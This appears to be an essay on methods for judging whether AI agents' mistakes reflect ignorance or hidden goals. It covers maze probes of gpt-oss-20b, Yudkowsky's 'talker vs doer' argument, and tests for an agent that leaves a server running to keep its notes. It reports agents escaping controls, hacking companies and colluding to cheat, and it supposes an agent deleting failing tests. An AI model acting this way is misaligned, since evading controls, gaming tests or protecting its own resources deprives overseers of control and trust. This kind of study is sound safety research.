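Arghal and colleagues used probes to check whether gpt-oss-20b's bad moves in their mazes made sense given what it believed. At each step, they decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. A model that heads efficiently for where it wrongly believes the goal to be is acting from ignorance, so these mistakes are little evidence about its aims.

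The share was 88.4% in grids with few walls but only 37.4% in full mazes. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often on a shortest path, so an inaccurate map can easily justify a wrong move by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map (about 87% versus 82.5%). If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, we would expect the moves to fit the map better. Arghal and colleagues think the mismatch arose because they reduced a blurred position to a single cell. Allowing several possible positions improved the fit, though it also gives any move more chances to count as right.

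When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The team then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

The key seems to have attracted the model, but the evidence is limited. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong in the grids without a door. For the grids with two routes, the published comparison doesn't include how often the model took the same route without the key, so it may have favoured that side anyway. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with making progress in games. They could test this by calling the object a "rock" in the prompt and changing nothing else. If the attraction disappeared,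 the word "key" would probably be the cause.

They also reflected and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and none of this significantly changed average performance. A model that favoured RIGHT could still produce this result. If the original goals lay equally often to the left and right, reflecting the grids would make some easier and others harder, and the average would stay the same. Comparing the model's performance on goals to the left and goals to the right would be a better test of whether it favours a direction.

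### The ambassador who didn't know about the invasion

Yudkowsky (2026), a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* that asking a model why it acted would tell us little, even though it seems easier than running these experiments. He thinks the part of a model that chats, promises and apologises doesn't control the part that writes code.

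His analogy is Friedrich von der Schulenburg, Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg passed on reassurances from Berlin and probably believed them. He learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. The Soviet government would have been wrong to take his friendliness as evidence of Germany's plans, even though he was sincere.

Yudkowsky bases this view on his own use of two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that the Hugging Face incident fits it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how, in July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their controls, reached the internet and began hacking other companies. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

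Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test, apologises, promises not to do it again and then deletes another. On Yudkowsky's view, whatever produced the promise may have had little influence over the code, so the broken promise doesn't show that the agent was lying or had a secret plan. By the same reasoning, a warm apology is poor evidence that the agent's goals are good, and both statements are mainly evidence of how the model talks to users.

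Yudkowsky's claim resembles Broersen's argument that chatbots don't act on what they know, but he limits it to current models and bases it on observation. It also fits some of the earlier evidence. For example, the models AISI interviewed often gave unhelpful accounts of their cheating, and Llama 3.3 70B usually followed instructions it had just predicted it would break.

The main objection is that the same network produces a model's apology and its code, whereas an ambassador and a government are different people. The apology may be uninformative because the model has no record of why it acted, so its explanation is a guess based on the transcript. People also invent reasons for what they did, and we don't usually conclude that someone else was in control.

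Text that comes before a model's action can also guide that action. In the maze, gpt-oss-20b mostly followed reasoning that researchers had copied from another decision. In the price-forecasting experiment, models almost never gave a forecast after writing that the outcome was unknowable. Even the agents that escaped over the summer seem to have acted on what they told one another, since Yudkowsky and colleagues say the agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. Talk between the agents may have directed their actions while talk with users did not.

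So when a model makes a statement, and whether the statement stays in its context, probably matter more than whether it comes from a "talker". To test this, researchers could place the coding agent's promise directly before each later edit in half the runs and a neutral sentence of the same length in the rest. If the agent deleted tests equally often in both, that would support Yudkowsky. If it deleted fewer tests when the promise came directly before the edit, the original promise may have been too far back to affect the edit.

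### Is the agent protecting its notes?

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent goes through a long list of servers and correctly writes that nobody needs server 7, but leaves it running. Server 7 also stores the agent's notes from earlier jobs. The agent may be protecting those notes, or it may have lost track of one item on the list.

The easiest test is to ask about server 7 immediately before the agent submits its list of servers to shut down. If the agent had forgotten that nobody needs the server, restating the fact should usually fix the mistake. If its goal is to keep the notes, it already has this information, so restating it is less likely to change the decision. But the question also reveals that server 7 is under scrutiny, and an agent trying to avoid suspicion might then shut it down. If the agent leaves the server running, it may only be copying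 an earlier draft of its list, as Hermes-4 70B sometimes reasoned correctly about an instruction and then repeated its earlier wrong answer.

Changing the value of the notes can also help distinguish an agent that is protecting them from one that overlooked server 7. The researchers could tell the agent in some runs that server 7 holds the only copy, and in others that there are two more copies elsewhere. An agent protecting the notes should keep the server running more often when it holds the only copy, while forgetfulness shouldn't depend on the number of copies. Raising the server's cost from $5 to $5,000 a month is less useful because it makes both kinds of agent more likely to shut the server down. An agent that overlooked the server is more likely to notice it, and one protecting the notes may decide that they aren't worth the money.

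An agent's errors may lean one way. Suppose there are 40 redundant servers, half of which hold the agent's notes, and the agent leaves 12 running, 11 of which hold notes. If it had overlooked 12 at random, 11 or more would hold notes only about once in 1,600 tries. The result would therefore show that something about those servers affects the agent's choices. That might just be names like "archive", which sound important, much as the useless key attracted gpt-oss-20b. The comparison also has to give the agent equal opportunities to make each kind of mistake. Haiku's poker errors were nearly all too passive, but its rule called for a raise so often that it had few chances to be too aggressive.

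To rule out the names as the explanation, researchers can reverse which action protects the notes. They could tell the agent that shutting down server 7 copies its notes to permanent storage, while leaving it on lets a weekly clean-up delete them. An agent with the goal of keeping the notes should now shut the server down. One that loses track of the server, or avoids anything called "archive", should still leave it running. This is the strongest of these tests because the suspected goal and the other explanations predict opposite actions. The test works only if the agent understands the new arrangement, so researchers should check that it can state which action would save the notes.

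Researchers can also train the agent to review server lists unrelated to its notes. If the agent was just bad at long lists, it should make fewer mistakes on all servers after training, including server 7. If it stops overlooking ordinary servers but still leaves on the ones with notes, difficulty with long lists explains little of that behavior. The training lists need to include plenty of servers that the company needs, or the agent may learn to shut everything down. A simpler version skips the training and measures the agent's error rate on ordinary lists, as Everitt and colleagues did with block heights.

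Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies here. We could explain the same behavior by saying that the agent wants to cut the bill but gets confused in just the ways that protect its notes. We reject that explanation because we assume that ordinary confusion doesn't match the agent's interests so closely. This is a normative assumption, but a fairly safe one if the agent keeps changing its actions to protect the notes as the arrangements change.

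### From 10% to 33%

How much should one of these results change our minds? Suppose we start with a 10% chance that the agent is protecting its notes and a 90% chance that it is just bad at long lists. We ask about server 7 before it submits its list, and it confirms that nobody needs the server but leaves it running again. Say this would happen 90% of the time if it were protecting the notes and 20% of the time if it were bad at lists. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is protecting them is now

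(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 33%

That is a large increase, probably enough to justify more tests, but weak competence is still twice as likely. If the agent had shut the server down after the question, the chance would have fallen to about 1.4%.

The answer depends heavily on the 20%. An agent that has no other goal but often copies its earlier drafts might leave the server running 60% of the time even after the question. The same result would then raise the chance only to about 14%. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking the same question about redundant servers that hold no notes. The 90% is harder to estimate because it depends on how an agent with a hidden goal would behave when questioned.

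Asking again about server 7 provides less evidence than it seems to. Applying the same calculation to a second failure would raise the chance that the agent was protecting its notes from 33% to 69%, but the calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the agent is copying its first list, it will fail every time for the same reason. Reversing the arrangement, so that shutting the server down protects the notes, is more informative. Suppose an agent that wants its notes would then shut the server down 80% of the time, and one that is bad at lists would do so 20% of the time. If the agent shuts it down, the chance that it was protecting its notes rises from 33% to about 67%.
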